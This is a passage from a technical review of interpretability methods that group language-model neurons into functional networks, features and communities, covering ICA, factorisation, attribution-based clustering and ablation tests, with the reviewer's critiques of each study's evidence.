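GPT-2 had far more matches but little specialisation. Nine of its ten templates matched networks on all four types of text. The 100 code texts had ten networks each, or 1,000 in total, but produced 1,021 matches. Some networks must therefore have matched more than one template, so the matches don't sort the networks into ten distinct kinds.

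### Why did ChatGLM3 show so few matches?

GPT-2 had 2,716 matches in total across all templates and text types, Qwen had 648 and ChatGLM3 had 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, and that ten components are therefore too few to recover the same networks from a single short text. They expect more components and longer texts to give more matches, but they didn't test this.

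The number of matches falls as model size increases, but these are only three models, and they also differ in developer, training data and tuning. ChatGLM3 has roughly twice as many parameters as Qwen and 97 per cent fewer matches.

To test this explanation roughly, suppose a model has $P$ equally strong patterns, ten of which are the templates, and each text reveals ten patterns at random. The expected number of matches per text is $100/P$. Qwen's 648 matches on 400 texts would imply about 62 patterns, which is plausible, but ChatGLM3's 19 matches would imply about 2,100. That many equally strong patterns seems unlikely, so unreliable estimates from short texts are probably a large part of the problem.

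One could test this explanation by decomposing the same long ChatGLM3 texts into 10, 64 and 128 components and counting the matches each time. More components also make accidental matches more likely, so the test would need a baseline, such as templates from shuffled activity.

### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues then masked the networks by switching off their output coordinates. They began with a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to classify news articles, which had an accuracy of 86.1 per cent.

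Masking one network at a time had very uneven effects. Accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent without network 5 (36 coordinates), to 66.4 without network 2 (21 coordinates), to 67.5 without network 9 (15 coordinates) and to 70.4 without network 8 (55 coordinates). Masking any one of the other six lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.2 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because network 7 also has 15 coordinates and network 10 has 72, and masking either lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

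For eight tasks, they compared masking all ten networks, which together hold less than 2 per cent of the coordinates, with masking a random 15 per cent:

| Task for GPT-2 | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
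| Inference (MNLI) | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 |
| News categories (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD, F1) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

The ten networks clearly contain output coordinates that matter far more than average. It is less clear that the networks matter as groups, because a few individually critical coordinates could have the same effect. If there were five such coordinates, a random 15 per cent of all coordinates would miss all five 44 per cent of the time ($0.85^5$). The table has only one random score per task, and Liu and colleagues didn't match the random coordinates to the networks by layer or variance.

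The sizes of the networks support this explanation. The ten news networks have 366 members in total but together cover less than 2 per cent of GPT-2's coordinates, which is at most 184, so each of these coordinates belongs to an average of about two networks or more. In a separate experiment with ten networks on the same news task, the union has only 86 coordinates. If both experiments use the same decomposition, the average coordinate belongs to more than four networks, and network 10 contains all but 14 of the 86. Removing network 10 lowers the score by 1.4 points, while removing all ten lowers it by 30.6. Most of the larger drop would then occur only when at least one of the other 14 coordinates is also removed.

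Masking is harder to interpret when networks share coordinates. If networks 2, 5, 8 and 9 all contain the same critical coordinate, masking any of them will damage the model, even if masking the rest of that network would do no harm. One would need to mask the shared and unshared parts separately.

Qwen and ChatGLM3 broke down more completely. With ten networks masked, Qwen scored zero on five of seven tasks and below 2 per cent on the other two, while ChatGLM3 scored between 0 and 14 per cent. Random guessing on a task with two possible answers would score about 50 per cent, so these models were apparently no longer answering in the expected form. This points to a general breakdown in writing rather than the loss of a particular skill or topic.

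Neither of these models has random-masking scores. For ChatGLM3, Liu and colleagues give one example, a summary of a news article. The model still wrote fluently with a random 15 per cent of its coordinates masked, although it mostly copied from the article. They then masked ten networks one at a time. Masking the largest, which has 4,016 of the 114,688 coordinates, still produced a mostly sound summary. So did masking the smallest, which has 761, apart from some repetition and stray characters. Masking the others mostly produced broken text, endless numbers or nothing.

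Liu and colleagues also did the reverse and kept only the networks. With 86 coordinates, GPT-2 still classified 68.5 per cent of the news articles correctly. When they increased the number of components to 512, they kept 1,606 coordinates (17 per cent) and the model regained its full accuracy. They conclude that keeping about 10 per cent of the coordinates is enough in practice, though the share varies by task and model.

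Some of the recovered scores are less impressive than they look. On CoLA, Qwen and ChatGLM3 both score exactly 69.13 per cent with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components. Two models are unlikely to match so precisely unless each gives all the sentences the same label. The experiment also lacks a comparison with other ways of choosing which coordinates to keep, such as by variance.

### Uses in pruning and in recognising related models

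In a later paper, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) used ICA to decide which neurons to keep when making a model smaller. They took signals from inside the feed-forward network, where each hidden neuron has one gate value and one "up" value, so their units are much closer to the neurons in ULCMOD. They also converted the signals to z-scores, which removes the advantage of high variance.

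They used CanICA, a version of independent component analysis that requires independence across neurons instead of across tokens. This restricts how much networks can overlap. If two networks each contained 10 per cent of the model's neurons and membership were exactly independent, they would share 1 per cent of the model's neurons, however the model was really organised.

For each layer, the ICA method divided 3,200 text samples into groups of 40, extracted 128 networks from each group, and kept every neuron that belonged to any of them. With 20 per cent pruning and the same correction for lost activity, it beat FLAP, an existing method that scores neurons by how much their activity fluctuates, on five of seven measures for Vicuna-7B and four of seven for LLaMA2-7B-chat. With 30 per cent pruning, FLAP did better on all seven measures for Vicuna and six of seven for LLaMA2. The networks are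 therefore a reasonable guide to which neurons to keep, but these results give little evidence that they work better than scoring each neuron separately.

The study analysed each layer separately to limit computation. Liu and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that networks span layers, and they leave the search for such networks to future work. The earlier study had combined all layers, but it analysed output coordinates, which are fewer in number.

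*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses functional networks as fingerprints to test whether one model derives from another. The method uses ten encyclopedia texts to extract 64 networks from the output of one transformer block in each model. It averages each network's activity at every token, which gives a sequence that is comparable between models of different widths. It then computes the rank correlation for all 4,096 pairs of networks between the two models, averages each pair's correlation over the texts, and reports the highest average.

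| Comparison | Fingerprint score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5, fine-tuned from LLaMA2 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B, trained separately | 0.21 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | 0.38 |

The high scores are evidence that a network's activity can recur in another model and isn't just an accident of one ICA run. ChatGLM3 has at least one such network, despite its few template matches. But the score depends only on the most similar pair, so one shared network that follows punctuation or position in the text could produce a high score even if the other 63 were unrelated.

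Tokenisation may account for some of the gap between families. The formula compares sequences of equal length, but models with different vocabularies often split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they aligned such sequences, and poor alignment would lower the score even if the models had similar networks.

### Factorising the activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, work with hidden neurons and replace independence with a different assumption. Their table $A$ has one row per neuron in a layer and one column per token. They approximate it as

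$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a "feature", a list of weights over the neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token. This is semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows negative weights because activations can be negative, but requires every strength to be zero or more. In the three-neuron example, this requirement rules out the patterns (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), because the poetry token would need a strength of −1.

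The algorithm starts from random tables and repeats three steps:

1. **Update the weights.** With $Y$ fixed, it finds the best-fitting $Z$ by least squares, $Z = AY^\top(YY^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.
2. **Keep the largest weights.** In each feature, it keeps the 1 per cent of weights that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. For GPT-2 it keeps 5 per cent.
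3. **Update the strengths.** It multiplies each entry of $Y$ by the corresponding entry of

$$\sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a table, and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The factor is above 1 where more of a feature would improve the fit, and below 1 where less would. It is never negative, so the strengths can't become negative.

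Step 2 also determines the total number of memberships. If 100 features each keep 1 per cent of the neurons, the average neuron belongs to one feature. With 400 features, it belongs to four. Even if membership were random, about 26 per cent of the neurons would belong to two or more of the 100 features. Finding shared neurons is therefore not informative in itself, but finding that related features share far more neurons than unrelated ones would be.

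Shafran and colleagues found that the features for Monday to Sunday shared many neurons with each other and few with randomly chosen features. They then amplified different groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that". Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven features raised the model's score for every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Thursday raised Thursday's score by 4.5 and Wednesday's by 0.6, and lowered the other five. Amplifying each day's own neurons raised that day's score the most, although Tuesday's rose by only 0.5.

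This is the best evidence here for allowing clusters to overlap. If each neuron could belong to only one cluster, the shared neurons would have to form a separate "weekday" cluster or join the cluster for a single day. Either choice would hide that the model appears to combine a general pattern with a specific one.

Shafran and colleagues evaluated larger sets of features in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the tokens where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than 75 per cent of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the others. The descriptions range from the single word "resonate" to historical documents, so many features are narrower than a topic.

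The researchers also added features to the model's activity while it generated text. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was, each from 0 to 2. The features scored higher than those from sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large set of features by reconstructing a model's activity) in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a method that uses labelled examples. The researchers kept each feature's best result from several strengths and both directions, but the average combined score in Llama was still between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2.

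The training data consisted of only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 chosen concepts. Factorisation doesn't use the concept labels, but the choice of concepts limits what it can find, as with ULCMOD's seven categories. The comparison with autoencoders trained on the same data is somewhat unfair, because training on so few sentences made them unstable. Shafran and colleagues left out ICA because earlier work had found it weaker than autoencoders at influencing a model's output, so we have no direct comparison between ICA and factorisation on the same activations.

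Factorisation can also build a hierarchy. For example, applying it again to $Z$, with fewer features each time, merges Saturday and Sunday into a weekend feature. The calculation links the levels, whereas ULCMOD's hierarchy is based on similar names in separate partitions. In Llama, 46 per cent of the tokens that the smaller features promoted most were also among the 50 that the merged feature promoted most, compared with 5 per cent for unrelated features. But some overlap is inevitable because the method builds each merged feature from the smaller ones, so a better baseline would merge random sets of features in the same way.

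### Several topics in one neuron

*Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) starts from single neurons instead of groups. In many neural topic models, each hidden unit has a weight for every word, and its highest-weighted words form a topic. A transformer's neuron also raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. Under superposition, however, its top words would mix several topics, which Lim and Lauw try to separate.

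They calculate a neuron's effect on every word, either directly from its output weights or by tracing it through the later layers. They take the words the neuron promotes most and link pairs that often occur together in Wikipedia, as measured by NPMI. A fast approximate method splits this graph into groups, and an exact solver picks the ten most strongly linked words in each group.

For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, this gives six topics. One contains "wholesale", "price" and "demand", another "pale", "dark" and "thin", and a third "trophy", "round" and "competition". The procedure will find topics in almost any large pile of words, so Lim and Lauw also applied it to random word lists:

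| Model | Topics per neuron | Topics per random list | Mean NPMI | Mean NPMI for random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6.8 | 5.8 | 0.130 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10.9 | 5.8 | 0.127 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7.0 | 4.9 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 0.039 | 0.038 |

These figures are for hidden neurons whose effects Lim and Lauw followed through the later layers. Random lists give almost as many topics as GPT-2 Small's neurons, so a count of six or seven topics does not measure superposition. Topic coherence is better evidence, and in GPT-2 it is about twice the random level. In LLaMA the average topic is no more coherent than a random one, although each neuron's best topic is still more coherent than the random level (0.128 and 0.122 in the two models, against 0.099).

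Lim and Lauw suggest that larger models may spread concepts over more neurons, that LLaMA may encode many subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, and that LLaMA's shorter word pieces make whole words hard to recover. If concepts are more spread out, examining neurons one at a time will miss more of them, and groups of neurons will be more useful. Their method doesn't form groups, but one could try to build them by collecting neurons that share a topic.

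### Sharing, topics and layers compared

| Study | What can belong to several groups | Where the topics come from | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, functional networks | Output coordinates | Comparing networks between text types afterwards | All together |
| Liu and colleagues, pruning | Hidden neurons, through their gate and "up" values | None sought | One at a time |
| Shafran and colleagues | Hidden neurons | Feature strengths found together with the neuron weights, then named | One at a time |
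| Lim and Lauw | Each neuron can have several topics, but there are no clusters | Promoted words, split with Wikipedia statistics | One neuron at a time |

Factorisation comes closest to inferring neuron clusters and topics together, because it updates the neuron weights using the current strengths, then the strengths using the current weights. It also lets a token express several features at once, while ULCMOD assigns each whole text to one module. ICA produces the same kind of information in its table $S$, but Liu and colleagues instead used the types of text to interpret the networks.

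None of these studies finds overlapping clusters of hidden neurons across a whole model. A researcher could stack all the layers into a single table and factorise it, but layers with larger activations would dominate the fit unless the researcher rescaled them. Keeping 1 per cent of the neurons would also no longer guarantee that a feature included more than one layer, so any spread across layers would be a finding rather than something the method required.

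Another option is to learn features first and then cluster them. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups learned features that are active together. A neuron can contribute to features in several groups, even if each feature belongs to only one. This adds a step between the neurons and the clusters, so the result also depends on how well the learned features describe the model's activity.

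## What is found when neurons are grouped by their effect on the prediction?

ULCMOD, independent component analysis and factorisation all group neurons by activity. But a neuron can be very active on a text without affecting what the model writes next, for example because later layers make little use of what it adds. Shilov and colleagues therefore start by estimating each neuron's effect on the prediction. Their method, neuron community discovery, groups neurons that repeatedly affect the same predictions, then tests each group by switching neurons off.

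The researchers applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, using ten million prompts. Each prompt is a passage that stops at some token, and the model predicts the next one. Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. The researchers added about 470,000 more, including computer code, quiz questions and passages that switch language, because they expected small groups of neurons to matter there. The search used no category labels, but this choice of prompts gave it some guidance.

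### Estimating a neuron's effect

Let $h$ be a neuron's activation at the last token of prompt $x$, and let $\hat y$ be the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The neuron's attribution score is

$$a(x) = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h}\,\right|$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the log probability of $\hat y$ changes as the activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation fell to zero. The estimate would be exact if the log probability changed linearly with the activation.

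A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2. The second neuron has four times the estimated effect even though it is only a tenth as active. Because the score is an absolute value and ignores sign, a neuron that makes the predicted token less likely can also score high.

One run of the model and one backward calculation give every neuron's score. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes that measuring from zero is simpler than measuring from the activation on a contrasting text, which requires another run. This matters for ten million assorted prompts because most have no obvious contrasting text.

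As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons whose role other researchers had already identified. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the same model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds in base 10 (6 + 8 = 14) and then converts the sum to a month. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average attribution on addition prompts included 17 of those 28, and 14 of the 15 neurons relevant to weekday questions. A random 40 would contain fewer than one of the 28 on average, so average attribution is a good guide, although it missed 11 of the addition neurons.

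Earlier work also provided evidence that neurons are suitable units for this kind of search. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a more refined gradient method to Llama-3.1-8B and found that about 200 neurons almost fully accounted for its choice between singular and plural verbs. In a separate comparison, they needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than output coordinates, which are the units Liu and colleagues used for functional networks.

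Gradient scores can still be badly wrong for individual neurons. A neuron may raise a token's probability directly while influencing later layers that lower it. *AtP* (2024) shows that these two effects can cancel in the gradient, so a neuron that matters gets a score near zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this among several known problems and says earlier work gives no general account of when such estimates are reliable. Later tests can reject a neuron that scores too high, but one that scores too low may never enter a group.

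### From lists of neurons to a graph

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers (150 in total). They left out the last two layers because attribution there seemed spread over more neurons. Taking five per layer stops one layer from filling the whole list, but it also means that a layer with little influence on a prompt still supplies five neurons.

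They then built a graph with a node for each neuron and counted how many lists each pair of neurons shared. The raw count is misleading because neurons that appear on many lists will often appear together by chance. If neurons $i$ and $j$ appear on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ lists, the number of shared lists expected by chance is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{n_i\,n_j}{N}$$

Shilov and colleagues weight each edge by a z-score, which measures how far the actual count $c_{ij}$ exceeds the expected one. A standard approximation, which may differ in detail from theirs, is

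$$z_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}-E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}}}$$

Here are three invented pairs, with ten million lists:

| Lists per neuron | Shared lists | Expected by chance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,300 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 40 | 0.9 | 41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00001 | 316 |

The first pair shares by far the most lists, but almost exactly as many as expected by chance. The second pair has a much stronger link. The z-score can also mislead, as in the third pair, where two rare neurons get a huge value from sharing a single list. Shilov and colleagues therefore kept an edge only if the neurons shared at least five lists and had a z-score of at least 8.

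An earlier paper, *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021), builds a neuron graph without this correction. It connects the most active neurons for each labelled class within one layer and bases the edge weights on how often two neurons are active together. Neurons that are active on every input can therefore have strong edges between them without having any particular relationship.

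### What the resolution parameter does

The next step divides the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong edges between them. Shilov and colleagues used an objective called the Constant Potts Model. For community $c$, let $e_c$ be the total weight of the edges inside it and $n_c$ its number of neurons. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c\left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

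The fraction is the number of pairs in the community, so each pair costs $\gamma$, the resolution parameter. Suppose two communities have $n_r$ and $n_s$ neurons, and the edges between them have a total weight of $e_{rs}$. Merging them adds $e_{rs}$ to the first term and $n_r n_s$ pairs to the second, so it raises $\mathcal{H}$ only if

$$\frac{e_{rs}}{n_r n_s} > \gamma$$

For example, a group of four neurons and a group of three with an average edge weight of 100 between them should merge when $\gamma$ is 64 but stay separate when it is 128. Raising $\gamma$ gives more, smaller communities.

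If two neurons each appear on a small and equal proportion of the ten million lists, their z-score is about 3,162 (the square root of ten million) times the fraction of their lists that they share. A $\gamma$ of 32 then corresponds to an average overlap of about 1 per cent, 256 to about 8 per cent, and 1,024 to about 32 per cent.

Unlike ULCMOD, the Constant Potts Model neither fixes the number of groups nor rewards equal sizes. Modularity, a popular objective that compares a community's edges with those expected in a random graph, can merge two small communities merely because the rest of the graph is large. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) proved in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* that the Constant Potts Model avoids this problem, because its best communities stay the best if we remove other whole communities from the graph.

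Finding the best partition is again too hard to do exactly. The Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, introduced, searches in three steps:

1. **Move.** Each node begins as its own community. The algorithm moves nodes one at a time to other communities when this raises the objective.
2. **Refine.** It looks inside each community for well-connected parts and may split the community into them.
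3. **Aggregate.** It treats each part as a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

The older Louvain algorithm lacks Leiden's second step. It can move away a node that connected two halves of a community and leave both halves in the same community with no link between them. In the Leiden paper's experiments, up to 16 per cent of Louvain's communities were disconnected in this way. Leiden guarantees connected communities, but it makes random choices, so two runs can give different results.

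No single value of $\gamma$ suits every community. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied a related objective and found no principle for choosing its parameter in advance. They also doubted that one global criterion could find all the communities when sizes vary widely. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six values of $\gamma$, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. The communities from the best single value, 256, later explained 5.7 per cent of held-out prompts, compared with 10.3 per cent for those from all six. Adding eight more values raised this only to 10.4 per cent.

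Shilov and colleagues kept communities of up to 128 neurons and removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on more than 20 per cent of the lists. A neuron can belong to only one community at each resolution. They acknowledge that this can separate neurons that work together, or assign a shared neuron to only one of the groups that use it. Pooling the six partitions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

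### Three causal tests

A community at this stage is only a set of neurons that often have high scores together. Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts from the same sources. They set neurons to zero at the last token and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. If $p(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ is its probability after the change, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

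$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when nothing changes. With natural logarithms, a token that falls from a probability of 1 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.69, and one that falls from 1 to 0.82 gives about 0.2. These are close to the two thresholds that the researchers used:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
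| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

A community counts as explaining a prompt only if it passes all three tests in the same layers. The sufficiency test alone would mean little, because any community would pass it in layers that don't affect the prediction.

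Layer necessity is a separate test because a community could pass the other two tests even though its layer as a whole contributes nothing to the prediction. Suppose some neurons in a layer strongly promote the word "salt", and the community cancels their effect. Removing the community makes the model predict "salt", so the community is necessary. Keeping only the community may change little, if "salt" was unlikely anyway, so the community could pass that test too. But removing the whole layer removes both effects and changes nothing, so the layer is not necessary.

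Shilov and colleagues tested every consecutive run of the layers in which a community has neurons. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs. Passing on one run is enough, so each community has several chances on each prompt.

A sufficient community here can replace the other neurons in the tested layers at one position, but it can't produce the prediction alone. Attention, the neurons in all other layers and the processing of earlier tokens continue as normal.

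Arora and colleagues warn that setting neurons to zero can also produce combinations of activations that wouldn't otherwise occur in the model, and their main tests set each neuron to its average activation instead. This is a greater concern when a test zeroes whole layers than when it zeroes a handful of neurons.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". This shows that the community has little effect on other prompts, but it doesn't show how often the community matters after "an". To measure that, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and tested six of the community's neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

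| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token had an average probability of 0.57 before any change, so removing six neurons usually ruined the prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Ten neurons out of 86,016 were enough to preserve most predictions. Removing the six did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, perhaps because the others tend to promote words that don't fit after "an".

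For example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential". Removing the community changes this to "crucial", which means nearly the same thing but doesn't fit the article "an". The community therefore seems to control the grammar of the choice rather than its topic. The model still produces some fixed expressions, such as "to give you an example", without the community.

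The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They kept the always-on neurons and set everything else in the six layers to zero. Since each neuron is in a different layer, we can name them by layer:

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
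| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, but the other five can replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Removing any one neuron raises the divergence by about 0.01 at most, so someone who tested the neurons separately would conclude that none of them mattered. The six separate effects add up to at most about 0.06, but removing all six neurons together raises the divergence by 4.5.

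Other communities have less redundancy. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in a prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the community's average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How many predictions the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. A single community passed them across at least four layers together on 8.7 per cent of prompts, and across at least twelve on 3.3 per cent. Most of this coverage doesn't need large groups. With a limit of 16 neurons instead of 128, communities still explained at least one layer for 6.7 per cent of prompts.

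The 10.3 per cent figure uses a loose sense of "explained", which can mean that a community accounts for the contribution of only one of the 32 layers. Random groups, made by shuffling neurons between the communities within each layer, still reached about 3 per cent by the same criterion. The 3.3 per cent figure for twelve layers is more impressive than it looks, because meeting the criterion in that many layers at once is much harder, but Shilov and colleagues give no shuffled figure for comparison.

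Shilov and colleagues don't treat 10.3 per cent as a limit on how much of the model's behaviour depends on small groups. The search may have had too few relevant prompts, the scores may have missed neurons, or the Leiden algorithm may have divided a group wrongly. They found that the results were sensitive to both the prompts and the resolution. Behaviours that occur often are also easier to find.

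### How many communities are about topics?

To see what the communities do, the researchers had the language model gpt-5.6-terra classify 5,281 of them. These came from the partition with a resolution of 256, and each had passed the tests on at least ten prompts. For each community, the classifier received up to 100 of those prompts, with the studied model's predictions before and after the community was removed. The researchers told it to judge by how the predictions changed, not by the subject of the text. The resulting classifications are better evidence of function than ULCMOD's names, which describe only the texts on which a module is most active.

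| Class | Share of the explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The largest class of communities completes expressions such as "each other" and "make up". Each suppression community reduces the probability of one word that the model would otherwise predict too often. One lowers "fractions" from 0.74 to 0.21 in a sentence that begins "we could conceivably give". There are few grammar communities, but the average one explains about 16 times as many prompts as the average topic community.

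About 475 communities, or 9.0 per cent, are labelled as topics. Each raises the probability of words from one field, such as football or abstract algebra. So a small group of neurons found without labels can affect a topic's vocabulary, which can't be seen from ULCMOD's activation matrix. But topic communities explain less than 0.2 per cent of held-out prompts, since all communities at this resolution explain 5.7 per cent and topics account for 3.0 per cent of those.

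The labelling rules probably make the topic class look smaller than it is, because the classifier could choose "topic" only if almost nothing more specific applied. For example, a community that promotes the word "exhibit" in texts about museums counts as promoting a specific token, although it could also count as a museum community. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and treat them as illustrations.

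The tests are also harder for topic vocabulary to pass. Suppose half of the next-token probability is on football words, and removing a community reduces this to 10 per cent, while the relative probabilities within each group of words stay the same. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$$

This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the community would fail the necessity test even though it had a very large effect on the topic. A change in grammar can easily pass the test because it often makes a word unlikely that was almost certain before.

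Shilov and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they haven't tested. A model may reserve small groups of neurons for frequent tasks that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this protects them from interference. A topic rarely determines the exact next word, so by this reasoning the model would have less need of a small, separate group for it.

### Ranking neurons by activation alone

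The finding most relevant to ULCMOD comes from a smaller experiment with one million prompts. Shilov and colleagues varied the score used to choose the top five neurons in each layer, but kept the graph method, community detection and causal tests the same.

| Score used to rank the neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
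| Activation × gradient for the token that actually follows | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |

All five scores with a gradient did far better than the three without one. The standardised activation, which is the closest to ULCMOD's z-scores, did worst. Accounting for the length of a neuron's output weights barely helped, so whether the vector a neuron adds changes the prediction seems to matter more than how long that vector is.

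This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model loses little without its least active neurons. A neuron needs some activation to have an effect, but the most active neurons needn't have the largest effect. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports a similar result for features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Only 18 per cent of the features chosen by activation were also chosen by a score that included the gradient.

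A neuron's higher activity on programming texts doesn't show that the model uses it for programming. We need separate evidence to show that activity-based clusters, including ULCMOD's modules, have a causal role.

However, the comparison doesn't show that these clusters have no causal role. The shuffled baseline is strict because Shilov and colleagues made it by shuffling gradient-based communities that had explained at least one prompt, so the shuffled groups still consist of influential neurons. Comparing the activation-based communities with shuffled versions of themselves would show whether activity helps to identify neurons that work together, but the researchers don't report this.

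The comparison also covers only the last token of each prompt. Shilov and colleagues give the example of "2+5=", where some neurons may process the numbers before others add them at the equals sign. Similarly, neurons might recognise football at the word "striker", and attention could carry that information to later tokens. A score from only the last token would miss those neurons, but ULCMOD's average over the whole text could include them.

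The groups also differ greatly in size. With 20 modules, ULCMOD's average module in Qwen2.5-7B has about 26,500 neurons, or about 200 times the 128-neuron limit for a community. If a topic depends on thousands of neurons with small effects, no community of 128 neurons would be necessary or sufficient for it.

Finally, a topic may affect many words slightly instead of one word strongly. Suppose switching off a cluster causes an average divergence of 0.02 per token, far below the threshold of 0.7. Over a 500-token text written by the intact model, the expected divergences add up to 10, so a typical text would be about 22,000 times as probable under the intact model as under the altered one. The cluster would then clearly affect the text as a whole, even if no single prediction passed the test.

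Researchers have measured effects of this kind for single neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested a neuron that responds to French in a model with 70 million parameters. Setting it to zero at every token raised the average prediction loss on French texts by 8 per cent and left other texts nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

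## Does switching off a cluster remove its topic?

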